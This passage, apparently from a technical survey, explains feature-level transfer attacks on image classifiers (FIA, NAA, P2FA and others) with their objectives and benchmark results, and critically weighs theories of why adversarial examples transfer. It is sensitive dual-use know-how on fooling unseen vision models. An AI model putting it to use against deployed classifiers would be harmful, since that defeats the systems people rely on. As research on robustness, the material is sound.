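The Activation Attack gives the features a destination. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, choose a picture of some other class and minimise the distance to its features at one layer:

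$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|h(x') - h(x_{target})\big\|$$

In this targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the other network assign the altered picture the class of a chosen one. To choose it, the attacker picks a class at random and then, from a small library of pictures of that class, takes the one whose features are farthest from those of the original.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.07 on the 0–1 scale (about 18 on the 0–255 scale), Activation Attack examples from DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class 75.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a targeted momentum attack. On ImageNet, with the same pair of architectures, the Activation Attack raised the rate of wrong answers from 47.8% to 80.6% but produced the chosen class only 2.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for momentum.

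Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the classes overlap too much in the ImageNet network's features, so moving towards the features of one picture of a class may not lead into a region that belongs to that class. They measured the angles between features and found that the classes were clearly separated in the deeper CIFAR-10 layers but not in any layer of the ImageNet DenseNet.

### Why a large distance can be a bad objective

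Two other early attacks, NRDM and FDA, work at a single layer and don't use the classification loss. NRDM maximises the distance between the adversarial and clean features. FDA suppresses features whose clean values are above the mean across channels and enlarges those below it, on the assumption that strongly active features support the correct class.

Neither rule accounts for how the upper network uses the features. Suppose there are three features with clean values (3, 4, 1), and the score for the correct class is twice the first feature minus the third. The weights are (2, 0, −1), so the second feature has no effect on the score even though it is the most active. Suppose the attacker can produce any one of three feature perturbations.

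| Feature perturbation | Distance moved | FDA's ratio | Change in weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +4, −1) | 4.24 | 0 | +3 |
| (−1, −3, +1) | 3.32 | 0.89 | −3 |
| (−2, 0, +1) | 2.24 | 0.49 | −5 |

FDA raises the ratio of the size of the features that began below the mean to the size of those that began above it.

Plain distance selects (+1, +4, −1), which raises the correct class's score. FDA selects (−1, −3, +1), which mostly changes the feature that doesn't matter. Weighted suppression selects (−2, 0, +1), which changes the features least and lowers the score most.

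Real attacks show signs of the same problem. With Inception-v3 as the source, NRDM fooled it only 90.2% of the time and FDA only 81.3%, while momentum reached 100% in the same tests. An attacker with full access to a network should rarely fail to fool it, so some of the distance these attacks create does little to change the prediction.

### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, use the slope of the correct class's score with respect to each feature as its weight. Instead of relying on the slopes at the clean image, their method (FIA) averages them over 30 copies of the image, each with a random share of its pixels set to zero. If $M_n$ is the n-th random mask and $g_y$ is the upper network's score for the correct class before the softmax, the weights are

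$$w = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{30} \nabla_z\, g_y(z)\Big|_{z = h(x \odot M_n)}$$

where C scales w to length 1. The attack then lowers the weighted sum of the features:

$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^T h(x')$$

The attack reduces features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and enlarges features with negative weights. The attacker computes the weights w once, before the first step, and then runs an ordinary momentum attack on the weighted sum.

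The gradient of this sum with respect to the image is $J_h(x_t)^T w$. FIA moves the image against this gradient, while ILA moves it along $J_h(x_t)^T v$. Apart from the momentum, FIA is therefore the second stage of ILA with $-w$ as the directional guide. ILA's guide is the change that a previous attack made to the features, whereas FIA's is based on how the upper network uses them.

#### What averaging is meant to remove

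According to Wang, Guo and colleagues, a classifier relies partly on features of the object and partly on noisy features specific to that classifier. Dropping pixels keeps the object's shape and general texture but disturbs fine detail. The slopes for object features should therefore stay similar across copies, while those for noisy features fluctuate and cancel out in the average. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 30 copies shrinks them to $1/\sqrt{30}$, or about 18%, of their original size.

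In the three-feature example, suppose the slope for the second feature is 3 at the clean image but averages zero over the masked copies. The clean image alone would give weights of (2, 3, −1), and the perturbation (−1, −3, +1) would look best, with a change of −12 compared with −5 for (−2, 0, +1). If other networks ignore the second feature, most of that −12 change would not transfer to them.

An ablation tested this idea by comparing three objectives: plain distance, weights from the clean image alone, and averaged weights. Averaged weights gave the highest success rates on every target, by a wide margin. Averaging over more copies generally helped, though the improvement levelled off, as expected if averaging removes random fluctuation. Dropping half the pixels reduced success sharply, presumably because too little of the object was left.

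The clean-image version is close to intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) with a very small mixing weight, except that it uses a class score instead of the cross-entropy loss. Its poor performance suggests that a fixed clean-feature gradient alone doesn't explain ILPD's success. ILPD adds fresh noise to the clean image at every step, and momentum or repeated steps could average over that noise much as FIA averages over masks.

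The ablation shows that averaging works, but not that it removes features specific to the source. A quirk of the source model could have the same slope on every masked copy and so survive the averaging. Averaging might also help by revealing features that can substitute for one another. Suppose the correct class's score is the larger of two features, with values of 3 and 2. At the clean image, only the larger feature has any slope, and reducing it to zero still leaves a score of 2. On some masked copies the other feature will be larger, so the average gives both weight.

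#### Results

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. FIA attacked a middle layer of each source model (Mixed_5b in Inception-v3 and Conv3_3 in VGG16). The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Source model | Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
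| Inception-v3 | Momentum | 100.0 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| Inception-v3 | Diverse inputs | 99.6 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 36.3 | 47.6 |
| Inception-v3 | NRDM | 90.2 | 60.3 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| Inception-v3 | FDA | 81.3 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| Inception-v3 | FIA | 98.3 | 83.5 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| VGG16 | Momentum | 80.3 | 81.1 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | Diverse inputs | 87.2 | 87.0 | 80.9 | 87.8 | 99.8 |
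| VGG16 | NRDM | 73.6 | 72.8 | 57.1 | 73.0 | 93.2 |
| VGG16 | FDA | 76.1 | 76.7 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 95.7 |
| VGG16 | FIA | 95.7 | 95.6 | 92.3 | 95.3 | 99.8 |

FIA roughly doubles momentum's success rate on every other network when the adversarial examples are made on Inception-v3. NRDM also beats momentum on the two related Inception networks, so examples made with an unweighted feature distance can transfer too. But when the source is VGG16, NRDM does worse than momentum on every target, and TAP similarly gained nothing from that source. FIA improves on momentum from both source models, which suggests that weighting the features matters more than attacking a hidden layer.

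FIA also works against adversarially trained networks, though its lead is less consistent there. Its examples crafted on Inception-v3 fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 54.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for momentum. The hardest target was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several models, which FIA fooled only 23.5% of the time, compared with 31.4% for a combination of three input and gradient transformations. Adding the same transformations to FIA raised its success to 50.9%. But when the examples were crafted on VGG16, adding the transformations made FIA worse on all five defended targets.

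Two of Wang, Guo and colleagues' choices probably favour FIA somewhat. They picked the layer from several candidates according to their test results. They also dropped 30% of the pixels when attacking ordinary networks but 10% when attacking defended ones, after testing both settings on some of the same targets. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of network to expect would have to compromise between the two settings. FIA also needs more computation than the ten-step momentum attack in the table, because computing the weights takes 30 extra passes.

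### Neuron attribution

A slope describes only the effect of a small change, so an important feature can have a slope close to zero if the output has levelled off. This problem is called saturation. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, presents the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), which tries to avoid saturation by tracking how the output builds up as the image goes from black to its full brightness.

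#### The path integral

Let F(x) be the source model's output for the correct class, and give a black image the value zero at every pixel. The path from black to the photograph consists of dimmed copies sx, where s rises from 0 to 1. Adding up the contributions of all the pixels along this path gives

$$A = \sum_i x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(sx)\, ds = F(x) - F(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Since F is close to zero for a black image, A is approximately the whole output.

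The chain rule divides this total among the features of a hidden layer. If $z_j$ is the j-th feature, its share is

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}(sx)\, \Big(\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}(sx)\Big)\, ds$$

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to the feature, and the bracket is how fast the feature grows as the image brightens. The shares of all the features in any layer add up to A.

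In practice the attacker replaces the integral with an average over n dimmed copies. One backward pass gives the sensitivity to every feature. The growth rates take much more computation, because backpropagation needs a separate gradient for each feature, which could mean nearly a million for each copy.

#### The approximation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues avoid this cost by assuming that the sensitivity and the growth rate have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages. The average growth rate is just the feature's total change between the black image and the photograph, so no growth rates are needed:

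$$A_j \approx \big(z_j(x) - z_j(0)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\Big(\frac{m}{n}x\Big)$$

The right-hand average is the only part that requires gradients. With n = 30, the attacker needs 30 backward passes.

For example, suppose a feature is sampled at three points along the path as the image brightens. The output's sensitivity to the feature is 0.6, then 0.3, then 0, and the feature grows at rates of 1, 2 and 3. Its sampled share is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.4. The approximation multiplies the average sensitivity by the average growth rate, which gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This is 50% too high, but it still gives the feature some weight, while the slope at the finished image gives zero.

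Its error comes from the negative covariance between the two sequences. Zhang, Wu and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the layers below and above the cut are independent parts of the network. But both sequences depend on the same dimmed images, so they may well vary together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also suggest that ignoring the link between the two parts improves transfer, because a target with a different upper network wouldn't share that link. The experiments don't test this, because they don't include the exact version.

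#### From attribution to attack

NAA minimises the sum of the approximate shares. If $\bar w$ holds the average sensitivities, which stay fixed during the attack, the objective is

$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \bar w^T \big(h(x') - h(0)\big)$$

The black image's features, h(0), are constant, so they don't affect the gradient. The attack therefore has the same form as FIA, except that its weights are gradients averaged over dimmed copies of the image instead of masked ones. Dividing the output into shares affects the attack only through these weights.

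Zhang, Wu and colleagues say that FIA's gradients suffer from saturation, but this claim is harder to assess because FIA already averages over altered images instead of using the clean image alone. Their implementation also follows SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies with added noise, so any advantage over FIA could come from dimming, noise or both.

They also tried two changes to the objective. One weighted negative shares differently from positive ones, and the other applied functions such as the logarithm or square to the shares, to emphasise small or large values. Weighting positive and negative shares equally worked best, as did leaving the values unchanged.

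#### Results against FIA

The main comparison again used 1,000 images, ten momentum steps and a budget of 16, with nearly the same middle layers as the FIA study. Each cell in the next table gives two average success rates (%), first on the three other ordinary networks and then on five adversarially trained ones.

| Source model | Momentum | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.9 / 16.6 | 78.0 / 39.4 | 81.5 / 51.4 |
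| Inception-v4 | 47.4 / 18.2 | 78.2 / 37.4 | 80.8 / 47.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9 / 22.9 | 76.6 / 51.9 | 78.3 / 59.2 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 49.0 / 22.7 | 81.0 / 47.9 | 84.8 / 60.7 |

NAA beats FIA on every pair of different networks, by about 3 points on average for ordinary targets and 11 for adversarially trained ones. Most of the improvement over momentum on ordinary targets therefore comes from using fixed weights averaged over altered copies of the image, which both attacks do.

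NAA's lead over FIA on defended networks may depend on how FIA is set up. With Inception-v3 as the source model, FIA averaged 43.8% on the five defended targets in its original study but 39.4% in the newer one, even though momentum did about equally well in both. Using the original figure would reduce NAA's lead from about 12 points to about 8. The discrepancy doesn't always favour NAA, since FIA did better in the newer study than in the original when Inception-ResNet-v2 was the source.

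NAA was strongest against Inception-v3 itself at deep layers, even though its examples transfer best from the middle ones.

### Several layers and repeated feature steps

FIA and NAA both use one layer and fix the feature weights before the attack begins. Newer methods relax one or both of these restrictions.

The Multi-Feature Attention Attack (MFAA) uses several layers. According to the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it combines gradients recursively, from deeper layers to shallower ones, to form guidance maps, then disturbs the features that the combined maps highlight. TAP also used many layers, but it measured plain distances and did not weight features by importance. Using several layers should make the choice of any single layer matter less.

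BFA takes its weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary attack. It also modifies FIA's loss to treat supporting and opposing features differently. NAA worked best when it treated them equally, but this may not hold for BFA, because its weights measure something else.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed P2FA, liken attacks such as FIA to a single step in feature space because the gradient of FIA's objective, $w^T h(x')$, with respect to the features is $w$ at every step. Only the lower network's Jacobian changes between steps, so the attack always tries to reduce the same features in the same proportions.

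The two substitute features from earlier show how this can weaken an attack. Their values are 3 and 2, and the score is the larger one. Suppose the attack can reduce the features by a total of 3. Weights taken from the clean image alone put all of the reduction on the larger feature, giving (0, 2) and a score of 2. If the attacker measures importance again after each small reduction, the attack first lowers the larger feature to 2, then lowers both together, ending at (1, 1) with a score of 1.

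P2FA's repeated feature steps help only if the importance changes between steps, because otherwise they add up to one longer step in the same direction. The conversion back into pixels also matters, because there may be no image within the pixel budget that produces exactly the desired features, in which case the attacker has to approximate them.

The Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) changes pixels the same way as FIA but updates the feature weights during the attack, using momentum to carry over earlier estimates. The direction in feature space can therefore change as the features change, without a separate search for an image that matches them.

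In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the source, P2FA had an average success rate of 69.3% over eight networks (including the source) and five defences. NAA averaged 40.5%, slightly above the 38.3% for momentum alone.

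## Why these methods make adversarial examples transfer

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM), linear backpropagation (LinBP) and the intermediate-level attacks change different parts of an attack, but several of them improve transfer by similar amounts. Li and colleagues used each method to craft adversarial examples on one ResNet-50, then tested them on 13 other ImageNet networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. I-FGSM succeeded 22.4% of the time on average, SGM 40.6%, LinBP 41.2%, NAA 46.4% and ILA++ 47.0%. Diverse inputs (DI), which only resizes and pads the image, reached 46.9%. Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) had the highest rate of these, at 57.1%. Researchers have proposed six explanations for such gains. Some apply to only one or two of the methods, and several are closely related.

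### Shared low-level features

Separately trained networks probably share simple early features, such as edges. Huang, Gu and colleagues made this argument when explaining the depth at which ILA works best. Wu and colleagues argue that skip connections preserve low-level features, so an attack that relies on the gradient through these connections should depend less on the source model's peculiarities.

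The path-removal experiments on ResNet-18, ViT-B and Inception-v3 fit this account, because each attack transferred better when the gradient excluded long paths. But the experiments only compare routes through the network, so they don't show which features the gradient on a given route responds to.

Wang, Mo and colleagues examined the features more directly, using SmoothGrad to map the image regions that matter to a network. They tested four photographs with DenseNet-121 as the source model. As they lowered the decay factor γ from 1 to 0.5, the highlighted regions grew from small patches to cover much more of the image. ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class also fell, from 41.4% to nearly zero on one photograph and from 19.7% to 5.5% on another. They describe the change in the maps as a shift from local to global features. This fits poorly with the original explanation, since edges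 are very local features. Four photographs are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

ILPD doesn't seem to also depend on the source and target sharing roughly the same lower network h. If it did, the success rate should vary a lot with where the attacker cuts the source model. In Li and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, each of the first eleven cut positions gave an average success rate above 53%. Even cutting straight after the first layer gave 53.1%, more than any rival method achieved.

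A cut that early leaves almost the whole network in the upper part. If the first layer were exactly linear, mixing its features would be the same as mixing images:

$$h(x) + \rho\,\big(h(x') - h(x)\big) = h\big(x + \rho\,(x' - x)\big)$$

With a mixing weight ρ of 0.1, the upper network's gradient would be computed on an image with a tenth of the perturbation. The real first layer isn't exactly linear, but the comparison shows that ILPD can work without many shared features below the cut. Shared features may still help explain SGM, and they are probably necessary for any transfer. But they don't explain why ILPD does so much better than I-FGSM on the same pair of networks.

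### Resemblance between nearly linear models

Linear classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn similar weights. If deep networks are nearly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, they should resemble one another too. A more linear source model should then produce more transferable examples, provided it still classifies well.

The VGG-19 with deleted ReLUs in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* supports this. Adversarial examples made on the fine-tuned version and on the one trained from scratch transferred about equally well to three unrelated networks, but only those from the fine-tuned version were unusually good at fooling the original VGG-19. Inherited weights therefore explain the advantage against the original, but the similar results on the other networks help to rule them out as the reason for the gain there.

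Linearity can't fully explain transferability, though. The modified network lacked the same ReLUs throughout fine-tuning, yet its transferability rose and then fell, so something other than the number of ReLUs must have changed. Guo and colleagues call the hypothesis "partially verified", which seems right.

Resemblance between networks also can't explain why LinBP improves attacks on the source model itself, since only one network is involved. And LinBP fails when the attacker applies it to too many layers, even though this makes the backward pass more linear. A more direct test would measure the angle between the source and target gradients with and without the ReLU masks in both networks. If linearity makes networks alike, the angle should be smaller without the masks.

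### Gradient alignment

Li and colleagues begin with the observation that if the source and target had the same gradient at every step, an attack on one would be an attack on the other. In their experiments the two gradients became less similar as I-FGSM continued, after some initial steps. To find out why, they split the source gradient into three factors:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \underbrace{\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}}_{\text{lower network}} \;\underbrace{W_k M_k W_{k+1} M_{k+1} \cdots W_d}_{\text{upper network}} \;\underbrace{(p - y)}_{\text{logit gradient}}$$

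W and M are the weight matrices and ReLU masks from the LinBP formula. The last factor, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits (the class scores before the softmax).

They then ran I-FGSM on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and replaced parts of the source gradient with the target's own values. Replacing either the masks or the logit gradient improved transfer considerably. The logit gradient mattered more in the early steps, while the masks mattered slightly more by the end. A real attacker can't make these replacements, because they require access to the target, but they show which differences between the networks reduce transfer.

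The source and target models' logit gradients become misaligned because the attack fools the source faster than the target. Suppose there are three classes, and the source now gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, with the correct class first. The target gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The logit gradients are (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01) and (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.70 between them. If the attacker instead used the source's prediction at a milder point, say 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the cosine would be 0.89. Li and colleagues suggest that a poorly aligned step can leave the target less fooled than the source, which makes the next step's alignment even worse.

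This gives a common way to compare the methods. Li and colleagues analysed every method in the next table except SGM and FIA, whose entries follow from their definitions.

| Method | Upper network's weights and masks | Logit gradient |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | At the adversarial image | At the adversarial image |
| SGM | At the adversarial image, with each residual module scaled by γ | At the adversarial image |
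| LinBP | Masks set to 1 | At the adversarial image |
| ILPD | At the mixed features | At the mixed features |
| ILA | Replaced by the fixed guide v | Replaced by the fixed guide v |
| ILA++ and NAA | Roughly, at the clean features | Roughly, at the clean features |
| FIA | Averaged over masked copies of the image | Constant, since only the correct class's score counts |

(SGM also scales the residual modules in the lower network, wherever the cut falls.)

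FIA avoids the disagreement over wrong classes, which SGM and LinBP leave in place, because it lowers the correct class's score without favouring any replacement. The ImageNet averages broadly match this division, since ILA++, NAA and ILPD, which change both factors, beat SGM and LinBP, which change only one. But in that comparison ILA++, NAA and ILPD also used random noise or transformations, unlike SGM and LinBP. DI did as well as ILA++ without editing either factor directly, so we can't conclude from the ranking that the logit gradient is responsible for the difference.

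The evidence is most direct for ILPD. The source and target models' gradients were better aligned under ILPD than under I-FGSM, particularly after the first 20 steps. Their masks and predicted probabilities were also better aligned. By step 100, ILPD's success rate was 4 percentage points higher. Li and colleagues set each step to a hundredth of the perturbation budget so that the attack wouldn't use it up early.

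The analysis assumes that the source and target have similar lower networks, so it doesn't measure how much the first factor contributes. Copying masks also makes most sense when the networks' hidden units correspond, but separately trained networks can represent the same feature in different channels, even when their architectures are identical. The results may therefore not carry over to less closely related pairs of networks.

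Gradient alignment is also so close to transferability itself that it only partly explains it. On this account, ILPD succeeds because its gradient resembles the target's, but this doesn't explain why computing the gradient at a milder point, applying a decay factor or removing a mask should bring the two gradients closer.

### Interactions between perturbed pixels

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) argue that a perturbation transfers poorly when its parts work only in combination, because the combination is likely to be tuned to the source model.

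They treat each perturbed pixel, or each square of a grid, as a player in a cooperative game. Let U(S) be the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score when the attacker applies only the parts of the perturbation in the set S. The interaction between parts i and j is

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[U(S \cup \{i,j\}) - U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S \cup \{j\}) + U(S)\big]$$

where the average runs over sets S of the other parts, with all set sizes weighted equally. This is the Shapley interaction index from game theory.

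For example, suppose a perturbation has only two parts. The correct class leads by 3 on the clean image, so U is −3. The first part alone raises U to −2, the second alone to −2.5, and both together to 1. The parts contribute 1 and 0.5 separately but 4 together, so their interaction is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. A negative interaction would mean that the parts contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions.

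Averaging over every set would be impossibly slow for a real image, but the mean over all pairs has a much simpler form. If Ω is the full set of n parts, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[U(\Omega) - U(\Omega \setminus \{i\}) - U(\{i\}) + U(\emptyset)\big]$$

#### What the proofs cover

If we use the loss in place of U and ignore terms above second order, the interaction between pixels a and b becomes $\delta_a H_{ab} \delta_b$. Here δ is the perturbation and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Summing these interactions over all pairs, including a term for each pixel paired with itself, gives $\delta^T H \delta$, which also measures how strongly the loss curves along the perturbation.

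The formula shows why extra steps should increase interactions. Suppose an attack follows the raw gradient in tiny steps whose sizes add up to τ. Along a direction with curvature κ, it moves $(e^{\tau\kappa} - 1)/\kappa$ times the initial gradient component, while a single step of size τ moves τ times that component. With τ = 1 and κ = 2, the multi-step attack moves 3.2 times as far. Both move equally far where the curvature is zero, so iteration concentrates the perturbation in the directions where the loss curves upward most.

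Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that multi-step attacks have larger interactions on average than single-step attacks, and that two transfer methods reduce these interactions. The methods are VR, an attack by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and a modified form of momentum. The proofs all leave out the sign and clipping operations that real attacks use.

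They have no such proof for SGM. They argue that decaying the gradient resembles dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, and cite a separate result that dropout reduces interactions. The comparison is partly right, because randomly switching off each residual module in the backward pass with probability 1 − γ would give exactly SGM's gradient on average. But SGM doesn't change the forward pass or the trained weights, as ordinary dropout does, so the result for dropout doesn't apply to it.

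Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extend the theory to methods including LinBP, ILA and FIA, but again handle SGM by analogy. For LinBP and ILA, they compare perturbations of equal Euclidean length, ignore terms above second order, and assume that the attack doesn't significantly change which ReLUs are active.

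This last assumption is a serious problem for LinBP, which seems to help largely by activating units that were closed. The proof also assumes only two classes. With two classes and fixed ReLUs, the class score is a linear function of the image, so the loss curves in only one direction, and the ordinary attack moves exactly along it. Any other perturbation of the same length then has smaller interactions, whether from LinBP or random noise. Random noise hardly transfers, so small interactions can't be enough to make a perturbation transferable.

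#### What the measurements show

Wang, Ren and colleagues also measured interactions in real attacks. The next table pairs each average interaction with the average success rate (%) on six or seven other networks, calculated from their results. The success rates come from 100-step attacks with a budget of 16/255.

| Source model | PGD | SGM | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.42 / 43.7 | −0.01 / 74.1 | 0.10 / 70.2 |
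| ResNet-152 | 0.93 / 39.3 | 0.04 / 72.3 | 0.27 / 72.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.91 / 52.8 | 0.40 / 77.2 | 0.24 / 82.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.78 / 51.3 | 0.31 / 79.3 | 0.14 / 80.1 |

The proofs leave open whether SGM lowers interactions, but measurements show that it does on every source model. Comparing SGM with VR is a stricter test of whether smaller interactions go with better transfer. On ResNet-34 and both DenseNets, the method with the smaller interaction also transfers better, though only by 0.8 points on DenseNet-201. On ResNet-152, SGM's interaction is much smaller than VR's, but the two transfer equally well.

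These measurements don't confirm the 2022 proofs, however, because they capture something else. The measured U depends on class scores, which would be linear in the image if each ReLU stayed on or off, as the proofs assume. The interactions would then be zero unless the leading wrong class changed, so PGD's values of 0.4 to 0.9 must come from that change or from ReLUs switching.

Wang, Ren and colleagues also varied the attack's settings to generate many perturbations of equal Euclidean length. Those with smaller interactions transferred better between ResNets and DenseNets in both directions. This correlation doesn't establish that smaller interactions cause better transfer, because changing the settings may also alter other properties of the perturbations.

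Adding a penalty on interactions to the attack gives better evidence. With DenseNet-201 as the source model, the penalty raised PGD's success rate on Inception-v4 from 37.6% to 63.0%. Adding it to SGM raised the average success rate by 4 to 8 points, depending on the source model. But the penalty alone did worse than SGM alone on all four source models. On ResNet-34, for example, it averaged 68.8%, compared with 74.1% for SGM. So SGM probably helps transfer in some other way besides reducing interactions.

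The penalty itself may also work for another reason. By the formula for the average, an attack can lower interactions by raising $U(\Omega \setminus \{i\})$, which favors a perturbation that still works with one part missing, much as attacking randomly altered images does. It can also raise $U(\{i\})$, which favors parts that each work on an otherwise clean image. Wang, Ren and colleagues divided the image into 256 squares, so an image with one perturbed square is almost clean, and the gradient is taken at a much less perturbed point, as in ILPD. The gain could therefore come from better gradient alignment, with smaller interactions as a by-product.

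#### A link to the wrong classes

The proofs and measurements don't explain why a perturbation whose parts reinforce each other should work less well on another network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because networks usually give a photograph the same correct class but often rank different classes second. If the source model ranks "dog" second for a cat picture, the attack will push the picture towards "dog", which does little to a target model that ranks "horse" second. Zhang and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that a single-step attack has smaller interactions when the source model spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong classes.

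Li and colleagues found the same disagreement over p − y in their replacement experiment, so the two accounts support each other on this point. But the proof assumes that differing second choices are what hurts transfer. The replacement experiment is better evidence for that because it changes the predictions directly.

### The direction away from the data

Wang, Mo and colleagues offer a theory specific to SGM. Networks tend to fail on images unlike their training data, so a perturbation that moves an image away from the data should fool many networks at once. They borrow a measure of this from Zhu, Sun and Li (2022). If p(x|y) is the probability density of images in class y, the density falls fastest in the direction $-\nabla_x \log p(x|y)$, and an attack's alignment with that direction is

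$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\langle \frac{\nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2},\; -\nabla_x \log p(x|y) \right\rangle\right]$$

(The definition in the paper lacks the minus sign, but the proof follows the version given here.)

Their proposition considers a network with a two-dimensional input and a single residual block, $\hat{y} = x + F(x)$. The loss is the hinge loss, which becomes zero once the correct class's score reaches 1. Two conditions apply at every x in the data distribution. The derivative of F has a norm of at most 1, and its second derivatives satisfy

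$$0 \le \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2} \le \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

Under these conditions, for some γ between 0 and 1, SGM's gradient aligns with the direction away from the data at least as well as the ordinary gradient does.

The proof first shows that the ordinary gradient's alignment is zero or negative, which means that on average the attack does not move away from the data. It then shows that SGM's alignment approaches zero as γ does. With a small enough γ, SGM's alignment must therefore be at least as good as the ordinary gradient's.

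That conclusion is weak, because when γ reaches zero, the residual module drops out and the attack always moves in one fixed direction. Any fixed direction has an alignment of zero, since $\nabla_x \log p$ averages to zero over the data. The proposition therefore shows only that SGM can avoid moving images towards the data, not that it moves them away. It also favours values of γ near zero, where attacks work less well in practice, and it can't be used to find the best value. For a module made of ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the conditions on those derivatives are almost uninformative about the networks in the experiments.

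Wang, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one theoretical explanation in a specific setting. They note that attackers can estimate $\nabla_x \log p$ in practice. Measuring A for SGM on a real ResNet at different values of γ would therefore test the explanation more fairly than the proposition does. If the explanation is right, A should peak at about the same γ as the success rate.

The idea has some independent support. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attack that Zhu, Sun and Li designed to increase alignment with the data distribution uses smoother activation functions and weakens the residual modules. These changes are much like those in SGM and the smoothed versions of LinBP. The similarity makes a connection plausible, but it doesn't show that this alignment causes SGM's gains.

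### Flat regions and smooth source models

An attack may also transfer better when small changes make little difference to its effect. "Flatness" has two meanings in this literature. In input space, it means the loss stays high when the adversarial image changes slightly. In parameter space, it means the source model's training loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

RAP, an attack from 2022, aims for flatness in input space. At each step it finds a small extra change r that lowers the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the perturbation to raise the loss despite that change:

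$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon_r} \ell\big(f(x + \delta + r), y\big)$$

This reasoning assumes that a target model's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the source's, so a narrow peak on the source may not be a peak on the target. The results in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) are consistent with this, because making perturbations shift-tolerant improved both ILA and ILPD.

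Several groups had found that a network makes a better source model if its training stops early. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) reported evidence against the usual explanation, that networks learn robust features first and more fragile ones later. The experiment used ResNet-50 networks trained on versions of CIFAR-10 containing mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. Transferability rose and later fell in much the same way with both versions, but if the explanation were correct, early stopping should have helped only with the robust one.

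Gubri and colleagues found that transfer was more closely linked to the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. Adversarial examples made on this network transferred best to all nine targets when it was between epochs 51 and 55 of training. The sharpness of the training loss, measured by its Hessian with respect to the weights, dropped abruptly after each cut. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, the transfer peak moved with it, except when the cut came before the network had settled. With no cut, transfer reached a plateau and stayed there.

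Cutting the learning rate changes many things, including the training loss, so this is only a correlation between sharpness and transfer. To test whether sharpness affects transfer, Gubri and colleagues trained source models to minimise sharpness directly, over unusually large neighbourhoods of the weights. Their method, RFN, improved on early stopping in every case, by up to 47 percentage points. Its networks classified ordinary images about as well as conventionally trained ones, so better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement.

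On ImageNet, the early-stopping pattern held for convolutional targets but not for two vision transformers, where transfer was low and levelled off without peaking. This may mean that flatter weights help less when the target has a very different architecture, or that transfer to the transformers was too low for a peak to show.

Parameter-space flatness can't explain the gains from SGM, LinBP or ILA, because none of them changes the source model's weights. It can only help explain why adversarial examples transfer better from some source models than from others. Gubri and colleagues report that combining RFN with SGM works better than SGM alone, as we would expect if the two methods solve different problems.

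Adversarial training is another way to get a smoother source model. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested RFA, an attack that uses a source model with a small amount of adversarial training. The next table shows its success rates (%) with ResNet-50, under the same 16/255 budget as their other experiments.

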